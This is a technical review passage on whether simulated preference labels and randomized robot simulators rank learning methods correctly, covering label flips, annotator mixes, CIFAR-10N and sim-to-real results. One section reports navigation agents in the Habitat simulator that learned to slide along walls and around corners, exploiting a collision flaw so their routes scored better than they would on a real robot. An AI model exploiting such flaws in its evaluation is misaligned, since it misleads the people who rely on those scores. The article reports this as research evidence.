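Uniform flips in the training labels would not change how the reward model ranks responses either, if labels were unlimited and the model could fit any set of scores. If annotators prefer one response 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap in reward is 2. After 25% of the labels are flipped, that response is preferred in 69% of them and the gap falls to 0.8, so it still scores higher. However, PPO is also penalized for moving away from the SFT model, and when the reward gap is smaller, the same penalty coefficient keeps the policy closer to that model.

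Real training sets are limited, so the damage from label noise depends on the data and the model. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analysed DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They proved that the error rate on new pairs can stay near zero even as the flip rate $e$ approaches 50%, if the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example clearly and there are enough labels. When they separate poorly, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same factor as in judging.

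Their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 50%, accuracy stayed high for longer on statements about "willingness to make acausal trades", which the model separated well, than on statements about "desire to remove safety precautions", which it separated less well. An instruction-tuned version was more robust, and a smaller model was less robust. The same flip rate can therefore be harmless for one starting model and damaging for another.

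Dubois and colleagues suggested that heavy sampling encounters more of a reward model's mistakes. An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. Suppose a small share $p$ of responses are traps, which are poor answers that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-n returns a trap whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose also that best-of-4 wins 52% of comparisons when it draws no trap, best-of-64 wins 60%, and a trap wins 20%. Flipping training labels makes the reward model worse, which raises $p$.

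| Share of responses that are traps | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.1% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| 1% | 50.7% | 41.0% |

The order reverses when traps make up about 0.4% of responses. This reversal depends on the errors being extreme. If quality and the reward model's errors both followed bell curves, drawing more samples would still help, though less than before, and best-of-64 would stay ahead.

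AlpacaFarm's results for best-of-n fit this account, but the general claim that flipped labels do more harm to methods that optimize harder still rests mostly on reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) shows that the amount of optimization matters under human evaluation. Plain PPO improved up to step 79 and had declined severely by step 158, although its reward score kept rising. BSPO, the paper's proposed remedy for over-optimization, improved throughout. In a separate simulation, 15% label noise lowered the true reward of every algorithm tested, but BSPO stayed ahead. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* likewise found that combining several reward models still helped when label noise rose from 25% to 35%.

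Random label flips alone have changed the ranking of DPO variants. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO-PRO, its new variant for unreliable labels, with ordinary DPO and Dr.DPO, an earlier variant with the same purpose. According to an AI judge, DPO-PRO generally did worse than the other two at low flip rates and better than both at high ones. Within DPO-PRO, weaker protection against label errors tended to work better with little noise, while stronger protection held up better with a lot. Adding flips to a simulator therefore influences whether a method that guards against label errors wins.

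Other experiments measured how much performance each method loses to label noise. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of training labels reduced AlpacaEval 2.0 performance by 8.7% for DPO, 5.4% and 4.1% for two other variants, and 2.9% for the proposed method, which penalizes only the words it scores as risky. Differences of this size could erase a lead of a few points. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* also reports substantial differences in robustness among DPO, IPO and two other methods.

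The choice of measure matters too. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral 7B with SimPO and with their own method, GAPO. GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose learned preference is easily disturbed. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Raw, original labels | Raw, 20% flips | Length-adjusted, original labels | Length-adjusted, 20% flips |
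|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 34.8 | 24.6 | 32.1 | 25.1 |
| GAPO | 38.7 | 29.9 | 35.7 | 27.8 |

GAPO leads in every column, so flipping labels did not change the order. GAPO lost less than SimPO in raw win-rate (8.8 points against 10.2) but slightly more in length-adjusted win-rate (7.9 against 7.0).

Some methods assume a particular kind of noise. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, corrects the training loss for a known flip rate. If $L$ is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\bar{L}$ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

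$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)L - e\bar{L}}{1-2e}$$

At a flip rate of 25%, the robust DPO loss is $1.5L - 0.5\bar{L}$, where $L$ is the loss on the label as given and $\bar{L}$ is the loss on the reversed label. Averaged over random flips, the reversed terms cancel and leave the loss on clean labels. A simulator that flips labels uniformly produces the noise this formula assumes, at a rate the researcher knows. Human errors have no known rate and are unlikely to be uniform, so the simulator may make robust DPO look better than it would on human feedback.

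### Annotators with different tastes

A varied annotator pool adds something that flips do not, because its members can want different things. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer method A's answers to method B's by 55 to 45, and the other 40% prefer B's by 70 to 30. A's share of all labels is

$$0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.45$$

so B wins with 55%. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of annotators instead, A wins with 52.5%. The two methods tie when the first group makes up 80%.

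Annotators disagree within both populations, so both could look realistic to someone who checked only that annotators vary. The weight of each group determines the ranking. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels in the first population would move B from 55% to 52.5% and leave it ahead, so random noise cannot correct a wrong mix of groups. In AlpacaFarm's pool, the weights depend on how many annotators ran on each underlying model, and there is no particular reason for these shares to match the mix of tastes among people.

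With more than two responses, how reward learning combines these tastes also matters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a standard reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of being preferred to the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can fit any scores.

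The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for university applicants, whose developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information has a utility of -1 for the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a small nuisance, and +20 for the rest. Its average utility is +3.2, but 80% of the labels oppose it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave it out.

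The same problem arises in their synthetic experiment, which has no stable minority. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its value is $a$ for everyone. Above 0.8, it is worth $2a$ to half of the annotators and nothing to the other half, so its average value is still $a$. The best option on average is 1. But option 1 has a Borda count of about 0.55, because half of the annotators rank it below most alternatives, while an option just below 0.8 has a Borda count of about 0.9. The learned reward followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts.

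Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned order matches the order of average values if each response's value varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other responses, and the noise meets a mild condition. Ordinary random inconsistency can meet these requirements, but disagreement concentrated on certain responses, as in the examples above, does not.

The set of responses can also change the order, even if the population of annotators stays fixed. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With only A and B in the data, A wins 60% of the time. When C is added, A still beats each of the others 60% of the time, but B beats C every time and averages 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. C could be just a slightly worse copy of B. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that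 standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and reports the same effect in a case study with language models as annotators. A simulator with the right population can therefore still produce a different reward model if the responses it compares are different.

Procaccia and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can always recover a population's average reward from comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two groups. Collecting more labels from a mixed pool may therefore not show which option people favour on average when the strength of their preferences is counted.

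The harm to a ranking of methods is often smaller than these examples suggest, because methods trained on the same labels all learn the same distorted target, and a judge drawn from the same pool shares the distortion. The ranking is more likely to change when methods treat disagreement differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and labels for harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of their method, which learns a range of scores for each response and relies on the low end, did so for 13%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% against 68%.

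That advantage comes from detecting where the two objectives conflict. A simulator that imitates disagreement by flipping one annotator's labels at a uniform rate contains no such conflict, so it would probably understate the method's advantage. A varied pool of simulated annotators could improve the ranking here, provided that they disagree about the same responses as people do.

### Errors that depend on the question or the answer

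Human mistakes are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. If the flip rate for question $i$ is $e_i$, the observed gap between methods A and B over $N$ questions is

$$w'_A - w'_B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-2e_i)(w_{A,i} - w_{B,i})$$

Questions with more label errors count for less in the ranking. If method A is better than method B on every question, A stays ahead as long as every flip rate is below 50%. If each method is better on some questions, the errors can change which one ranks first. For example, if half of the questions are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 40%, the easy questions count for more.

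| Win-rate | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, true | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Method B, true | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| Method A, observed | 59% | 50% | 54.5% |
| Method B, observed | 50% | 52.8% | 51.4% |

B is truly better by 2 points, but the annotators put it 3.1 points behind because their mistakes hide most of its advantage on hard questions. If the annotators in the table are people, they would rank A first, while a simulator with uniform flips would rank B first. The simulator's ranking would be closer to the truth but would still not transfer to human feedback.

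Errors on close pairs seem to do less damage in training. Im and Li also studied labels that become less reliable as the two responses get closer in quality, and obtained guarantees and experimental trends similar to those for uniform flips. They did not test the case where hard pairs also favour a different method, which reverses the order in the table.

A taste for some irrelevant feature is more dangerous, because its errors all push in one direction. Suppose that an annotator picks the longer response in 20% of comparisons regardless of quality, and judges correctly in the rest. Method A would win 55% on quality, and its responses are longer than the reference model's in 40% of comparisons. Method B would win 52%, and its responses are longer in 80%. The observed win-rates are

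$$0.8 \times 55 + 0.2 \times 40 = 52\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 52 + 0.2 \times 80 = 57.6\%$$

so B overtakes A. The ranking would still transfer if people had the same taste to the same degree, as may have happened in AlpacaFarm. Varied judges help only if their tastes differ.

Cho and colleagues compared random label flips with flips that depended on response length. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's preference data and measured how often it identified the preferred response in held-out pairs. When the flips depended on length in a way that taught the model to favour short answers, Dr.DPO, a method designed for unreliable labels, fell below ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. GAPO came first with both kinds of flips, so the choice of the best method would not have changed. Both kinds were artificial, and the experiment did not test which one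 more closely resembles human errors.

### Human and synthetic errors in image classification

Image classification offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can check human labels against known correct ones. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid three crowdworkers per image to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, 9% of labels are wrong when chosen by majority vote, and 17% to 18% are wrong when taken from one worker per image. A deliberately difficult version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong.

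The team then generated synthetic errors that matched how often workers confused each class with each other class, such as trucks with cars. The synthetic errors differed only in that they did not depend on the individual image, so a clear picture of a truck was as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one. Statistical tests confirmed that the human errors did depend on the image.

Wei and colleagues trained 18 methods, most of them designed to cope with label errors, on both kinds of labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for seven of the methods when 40% of the labels were wrong.

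| Method | Synthetic errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 93.6 | 92.6 |
| ELR+ | 87.4 | 91.1 |
| GCE | 87.1 | 80.7 |
| Backward correction | 86.8 | 77.6 |
| Standard training | 86.7 | 77.7 |
| Co-teaching | 85.7 | 83.8 |
| ELR | 81.9 | 83.6 |

DivideMix and ELR+ came first and second with both synthetic and human label errors, so a researcher using synthetic errors would have found the best method. The order of the methods below them changed. ELR, which discourages a network from memorizing labels that look wrong, was 4.8 points worse than standard training with synthetic errors but 5.9 points better with human errors.

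Across all 18 methods, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.38 at 9% errors, 0.09 on one of the single-worker sets and 0.00 at 40% errors. Excluding DivideMix and ELR+ lowers the correlation at 40% to -0.43. These correlations somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because eight of the methods were within half a point of one another with synthetic errors at the 40% rate, so their order there means little. The reversal between ELR and standard training is much too large for such near-ties to explain.

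Wei and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images, and a network memorizes those errors more easily than random ones. A method that looks for hard-to-learn labels would then miss many human mistakes. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) similarly found that methods designed for noisy labels improved results less on real-world datasets than on synthetic ones. Backward correction, which applies the same idea as robust DPO to images, did about as well as standard training at the 40% error rate with both human and synthetic errors. This experiment therefore gives no sign that synthetic noise made backward correction look better than it would with human errors.

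Even DivideMix's success depends on the kind of noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) degraded the data itself to create ambiguity. DivideMix and Co-teaching then failed in ways they did not when imperfect annotators produced the same amount of noise.

Some results do carry over from synthetic to human label errors. *LARP* (2025) studied how much performance is lost when a dataset is filtered once for several learning methods instead of separately for each, and found similar patterns with uniform synthetic errors and with a single-worker label set from CIFAR-10N. That experiment measured how the loss changes with conditions such as dataset size, which is a less demanding test than ranking 18 methods.

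Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, compared rules for choosing which quarter of the training images to keep. Before the main training runs on CIFAR-10N, they recorded several predictions, including that their rule TRV would beat random selection and that EL2N, a common rule that keeps the images with the largest errors, would do worse than random. Both predictions held at human labeling error rates of 9% and 40%.

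The order of Horváth and colleagues' own two rules, TRV and DR-IS, was less stable. TRV beat DR-IS under every kind of synthetic error they tried, and also at 9% human errors, by 86.5% to 84.3%. At 40% human errors, DR-IS won by 71.4% to 66.8%. Before training, they had measured how readily each rule's scores favoured mislabelled images, and DR-IS already looked slightly better on the 40% set.

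## What does domain randomization do for robots, and where does it fail?

Random label errors predicted method rankings poorly in image classification because human errors follow a pattern. Robotics has a similar problem with simulated physics, and researchers there have randomized their simulators since the 1990s. They usually want a policy that works on a real robot, not a ranking of methods, but their results still show which simulator errors random variation can make up for.

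### Training across many versions of a simulator

Every simulator differs from the real world, and a learning algorithm may rely on the differences. For example, a simulated robot can learn a way of walking that works only with the simulator's idealized motors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the remedy of randomizing the simulation to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during learning. This was arguably the first time a controller learned in simulation worked on a real robot. In 1997 Jakobi proposed the "radical envelope of noise" hypothesis, which holds that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" a simulation is, because a controller that performs reliably in it will still work in reality.

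*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (Tobin, Biewald and colleagues, 2017) summarizes Jakobi's advice to completely randomize every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality, and slightly randomize those that do. A controller cannot rely on a cue that changes at random from run to run. For example, if the table has a different colour in every simulated image, a detector has to find objects by their shape, which is the same for the real objects.

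To apply the idea today, engineers choose which properties of the simulator to vary and set a range for each. They draw new values at the start of every simulated run, train one policy across all the runs, and then deploy it on the real robot, often with no further training. If $\xi$ is one set of drawn values and $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the expected reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$ under those values, training maximizes

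$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Engineers choose the distribution $p(\xi)$, which determines what varies and how often each value comes up. According to Muratore and colleagues, most engineers draw each property independently from a uniform or normal distribution, which ignores any correlation between properties.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot called Minitaur this way. They set each range according to how well they knew the property and how much it changes in use. The table shows five of the ten ranges.

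| Property | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80% to 120% of the default | The team had weighed the parts |
| Inertia | 50% to 150% of the default | The team had only estimated it |
| Delay in control | 0 to 40 milliseconds | It fluctuates on the robot's computer |
| Battery voltage | 14.0 to 16.8 volts | It depends on the charge |
| Friction with the floor | 0.5 to 1.25 | This is typical of rubber feet on carpets |

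Random variation can work even when the simulation looks nothing like reality. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. The training images were crude renderings with random colours and patterns on every surface, random lighting, random clutter and small changes in camera position. On 480 real webcam images, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene. Most of the networks were first trained on real photographs of other things, but starting from random weights worked as well in most cases. The networks were still more accurate on simulated images, where the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm.

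The 2017 grasping project randomized the objects themselves. Its networks trained on a million scenes containing shapes assembled at random from parts of other objects, and then succeeded in 80% of grasp attempts on a real robot.

Later evidence contradicts the strongest reading of Jakobi's hypothesis, that accuracy doesn't matter at all. Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, trained detectors on eight sets of simulated images that differed in graphics quality. All eight sets varied the camera position and other properties. On real images, error across the image plane fell with every step up in quality, from 4.4 cm with the crudest graphics to 0.5 cm with the best. Adding directional lights produced the largest improvement. Variety also helped in a second experiment with unfamiliar backgrounds and clutter, where the detectors needed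 both random textures and random distractor objects in training.

### When theory predicts a small gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which a policy trained only in randomized simulation will do well in reality. They treat each setting of the simulator as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and the reward. The simulator is a set of such processes, and the theory assumes that one of them, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is the real world. The sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it loses there compared with the best possible policy:

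$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

The main argument of the proof starts with a policy that loses at most $C$ in each of $M$ equally likely settings. Perfect domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average reward, so the average loss of the policy it finds is also at most $C$. Losses are never negative, so this policy's loss in any single setting, including the real one, is at most $MC$. If the set of simulators is infinite, the bound becomes roughly $C/\nu$ plus a small term, where $\nu$ is the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality and the small term accounts for the remaining mismatch.

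The remaining step is to show that some policy has a small $C$, which requires memory. Suppose a robot has to push a puck that may be light or heavy, and the two look the same. A policy that reacts only to what it currently sees must use the same force for both, so it keeps making the same mistake with at least one of them. A policy with memory can push once, see how far the puck moved and adjust. Chen and colleagues proved that such a policy's total loss over a run of $H$ steps grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{H}$. A run 100 times as long then has about ten times the total loss, or a tenth of the loss per step. If each pair of settings behaves clearly differently in at least one situation, the total loss grows even more slowly, about as fast as $(\log H)^3$.

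The guarantee assumes that the set of simulators contains reality, and it needs two more conditions. First, the policy must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited time, so that it can recover from early mistakes. A robot that can't get up after a fall would violate this condition. Second, if the set is infinite, there must be a real chance of drawing a simulator in which the policy performs about as well as it would in reality. If either condition fails, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate.

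Results from a robot hand that OpenAI trained to solve a Rubik's cube are consistent with the theory's emphasis on memory. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy with memory entirely in randomized simulation. They found clear signs that the policy adapted to its surroundings during use, even though its weights were fixed.

### Errors outside the range

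Chen and colleagues assume that the simulated set includes reality, but engineers often can't be sure that theirs does. Tan and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. They trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three setups: a standard simulator, the same simulator with random pushes, and an improved simulator with random pushes. They then ran the best three from each setup on the real robot, three times each. All nine did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator performed comparably on the robot.

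The improvements concerned the motors and the control delay. The standard simulator used idealized motors, but real motors' torque levels off at high currents. It also showed the effect of each command instantly, while the real controller had a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds. Correcting only one of these errors was not enough. The experiment used random pushes instead of random physical properties, but the team found that the two had similar effects. Varying the strength of an idealized motor by 20% still produces an idealized motor, so a wider range would not have added the missing behaviour. After both corrections, randomization did narrow the remaining gap.

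*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) found that randomization can also be unnecessary. The team trained another four-legged robot, the Laikago, without randomization, and its policies walked on the real machine straight away. An earlier team had failed to do this with the same model of robot. Xie and colleagues suspected that two design choices explained the difference: their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors responded softly to errors in joint position. The robot often fell sideways without the velocity estimate, and it also failed with stiff motors. Adding randomization fixed neither version, and training the version without the velocity estimate on sideways pushes didn't fix it either. To limit damage to the hardware, the team tested the robustness of only one policy per gait on the real robot, so the exact tolerances are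 less certain than the failures.

Soft materials are even harder, because simulators model them poorly. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works up to November 2026, describes a cloth-handling robot that Matas and colleagues trained in randomized simulation in 2018. The robot succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time when folding cloth diagonally and 47% when hanging it. Across four cloth projects, He and Xu conclude that heavier randomization did the least to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. It helped more to change what was transferred from simulation, for example to a single flinging motion instead of a whole policy. They also expect randomization to work less well for touch than for vision, but found no controlled study of this.

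### Ranges that are too wide

Making every range very wide reduces the risk of missing the real conditions, but it also makes the policy cautious, because the policy must handle conditions it will never meet. Tan and colleagues found that controllers trained with randomization performed more evenly across test conditions but earned less reward on average. Xie and colleagues measured a top trotting speed of 0.9 metres per second with randomization and 1.1 without it, both in simulation and on the real robot.

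Greater tolerance of one problem can also reduce tolerance of others. In simulation, Xie and colleagues' policies without velocity estimates tolerated a control delay of 12 milliseconds, and randomization raised this to 38 milliseconds. But it also reduced the extra weight they could carry from 18 to 9 kg and the sideways push they could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. The real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, so the added tolerance was unnecessary. When the team randomized only the delay, on policies with their normal design, delay tolerance rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds, so randomization can fix a problem that is present. They recommend finding out which properties cause failures, then randomizing only those.

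Very wide randomization ranges can include impossible tasks. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. When they varied the sizes of the parts widely, many of the simulated tasks had no solution because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short. These tasks make learning harder without preparing the policy for real ones.

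### Setting the ranges automatically

OpenAI's cube-solving hand used automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges of simulated properties as the policy improves. According to Muratore and colleagues, it extends the limits of each property separately until the policy's reward drops by more than a set amount. The policy therefore trains on easy conditions first and harder ones later, and engineers no longer have to guess every range. However, the ranges depend on how much variety the policy can handle in simulation, which may be more or less than the real world contains.

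The hand's success came from both randomization and a more accurate simulation. When Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands, the joints moved differently. They added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and adjusted the model to match the real hand's movements more closely, which improved performance significantly.

Chebotar and colleagues' method, SimOpt, uses real data to set the distribution itself:

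1. Train a policy in simulators drawn from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy a few times on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in many simulators drawn from the distribution, and measure how far each simulated recording is from the real one.
4. Shift the distribution towards the simulators that came closest, then train again.

SimOpt limits the size of each shift because the recordings come from a policy trained on the old distribution and may be a poor guide to distributions far from it. It needs only recordings of the real robot's movements, not a measure of the robot's success. It produced policies that worked on two real robots, one doing the peg task and the other opening a drawer. But it can only choose among the simulators its parameters can describe, so it would not have discovered Minitaur's motor problem if the motor model had no parameter for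 it.

Engineers still set most randomization ranges by trial and error, according to He and Xu. Language models have begun to do some of this work, and one system, DrEureka, has matched human-designed ranges and reward functions. For teams with a simulator and little real data, He and Xu suggest correcting whatever they can measure, randomizing what remains uncertain, and giving the policy enough memory to adapt. They present this as a starting point to test, because few experiments separate the effects of the three steps. They graded 43 claims about transfer from simulation. Of these, 34 rested on a comparison that isolated the component in question, but only three of those 34 also reported how much results varied between trials. They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims they graded across robot learning.

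### Covering human tastes is not enough

In simulated feedback, each simulated annotator corresponds to one setting of a robot simulator, the pool of annotators to the range of settings, and people to the real world. Dubois and colleagues followed Jakobi's recipe when they shuffled the order of the two responses in AlpacaFarm. A response's position doesn't affect its quality, so randomizing it keeps a policy from gaining by it. They could not randomize length in the same way, because it is a property of the response itself and people care about it too.

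Random label flips fit the analogy less well because they don't vary what annotators want or make any misleading cue unreliable. They resemble the random noise that Tobin and colleagues added to their detector's training images, which was the only factor they tested that did not affect accuracy on real images. Flips did change AlpacaFarm's results, but apparently by making the reward model worse.

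The analogy breaks down because a ranking of methods depends on a whole population of people at once, whereas a robot policy needs to work in only one real setting. A policy with memory can also adapt to that setting once it is there. Reward models usually receive no information about who supplied a label, so they learn one blend of everyone's preferences, like the robot that must push light and heavy pucks with the same force.

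The weight given to each kind of annotator therefore matters in a different way. Suppose that a simulator covers human tastes perfectly, so that for every type of person there is a simulated annotator who judges identically. Let $p_k$ be the share of people of type $k$, $q_k$ the share of simulated annotators of that type, and $\Delta_k$ method A's win-rate against method B among them, minus 50%. People put A ahead by $\sum_k p_k \Delta_k$ and the simulator puts it ahead by $\sum_k q_k \Delta_k$. The two results differ by at most

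$$\Big|\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\Delta_k\Big| \;\le\; d\,(\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

where $d$ is the share of simulated annotators who would have to change type to match the population. If every type prefers the same method, any weights give the right order. If types disagree, the order is safe only when people's overall preference is larger than this limit.

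In the earlier example, the groups making up 90% and 10% of people had $\Delta$ values of +5 and -20, so A led by 2.5 points overall. Because those values are 25 points apart, the order stays the same as long as the simulator's group shares are wrong by less than 10 percentage points. This calculation also assumes that the policies being judged stay the same. In a full test of ranking transfer, the policies would change because the weights affect training as well.

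Weights also matter for robot policies, but less decisively. Under Chen and colleagues' limit of $C/\nu$, halving the chance of drawing a realistic simulator doubles the possible loss. Apart from the mismatch term, though, a policy with memory can still make its loss per step as small as desired over a long enough run. More data doesn't correct a ranking in the same way, because collecting more labels from a wrongly weighted pool only makes the wrong answer more certain. Engineers face a problem closer to this one when they pool training data from many robots. He and Xu report that Hejna and colleagues (2025) improved on equal weighting by over 40%, and on weights chosen by experts by over 20%, just by changing how much each dataset counted.

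Researchers might set the annotators' weights with an approach like SimOpt's. They could collect human labels on a sample of preference pairs, adjust each simulated annotator's share until the pool's labels match the human ones, and repeat the check as training changes the responses. Repeating it would be important because a pool that matches people on an SFT model's short answers may not match them on the longer answers that PPO later produces. Reweighting can't add a preference that none of the simulated annotators has, just as SimOpt can't add a motor effect that the simulator lacks.

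Even in robotics, a simulator that produces working policies can misrank design choices. When Tan and colleagues' controllers received more sensor readings, they did better in simulation but worse on the real robot, with or without randomization.

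## Does randomizing a robot simulator help it rank policies correctly?

Randomizing a simulator has helped more with training a good policy than with ranking several policies correctly. In the two experiments that compared randomization with a more accurate simulator, the more accurate simulator ranked policies better.

Most of this evidence comes from running the same trained policies in simulation and on a real robot, so only the test setting differs. *H2RBench* trained each method separately for each setting, which brings it closer to a full test of ranking transfer.

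### An error that agents learned to exploit

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes used for a public navigation contest in 2019. They trained nine agents in simulation to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room. Each agent used colour images, a depth sensor, or depth that another model had estimated from colour images. A run succeeded if the agent stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

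The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts, scanned each one in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each agent then made the same five trips through each layout three times, both in the scan and on a real wheeled robot. This came to 810 runs, half of them real. The real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute.

With the contest's settings, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

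Part of the problem was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated agent hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. The agents learned to push into walls and slide around corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through an obstacle, so a route with sliding could look shorter than the shortest possible route.

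The team then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random movement noise based on measured errors in this type of robot's movements. The best version had sliding off and no noise, and its correlation for success was 0.844. The contest's settings also had no movement noise, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model did not match the robot's real errors, so the result is evidence against adding inaccurate noise, and a better noise model might have helped.

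The team also scored agents by SPL, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives a successful run less credit the longer its path is compared with the shortest route. The table lists the agents in order of their real scores. "Full" noise is the measured amount, and "half" is half of it.

| Input | Noise in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
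| Depth sensor | Full | Off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Full | Off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth sensor | None | On | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Colour images | None | On | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth sensor | Half | Off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | None | On | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | Half | Off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour images | Full | Off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
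| Colour images | Half | Off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Sliding distorted the order because it helped some agents much more than others, adding 0.36 to one agent's simulated score and nothing to another's. Turning it off raised the correlation for SPL from 0.60 to 0.88 and reduced wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five out of 36. The MMRV, calculated from the table, fell from about 0.11 to 0.04. The agent that did best in the real world ranked first in both versions, but its lead was only 0.01 with sliding on.

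The corrected simulator would probably rank new agents somewhat less accurately, since the team chose the settings that worked best for these nine. But overfitting probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the team tried only 22 versions and the one change that mattered removed a known physical error.

A correct ranking also depended on simulating the room where the robot was tested. Kadian and colleagues ran the same agents in scans of furnished homes, offices and other buildings. The correlation between those scores and the robot's scores in the laboratory, calculated from the published results, is only about 0.24 with sliding off, compared with about 0.74 with sliding on. Turning sliding off therefore lowered the correlation here, although it had helped in the simulated copy of the laboratory. The buildings were more cluttered than the laboratory, and the agents might have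 ranked differently there on a real robot too. But a developer choosing an agent for the laboratory would have learned little from the corrected simulator without a scan of that room.

The correlation also depended on the quality of the scan. It fell by 23% when the team deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scan's surfaces.

### Noise in training and noise in testing

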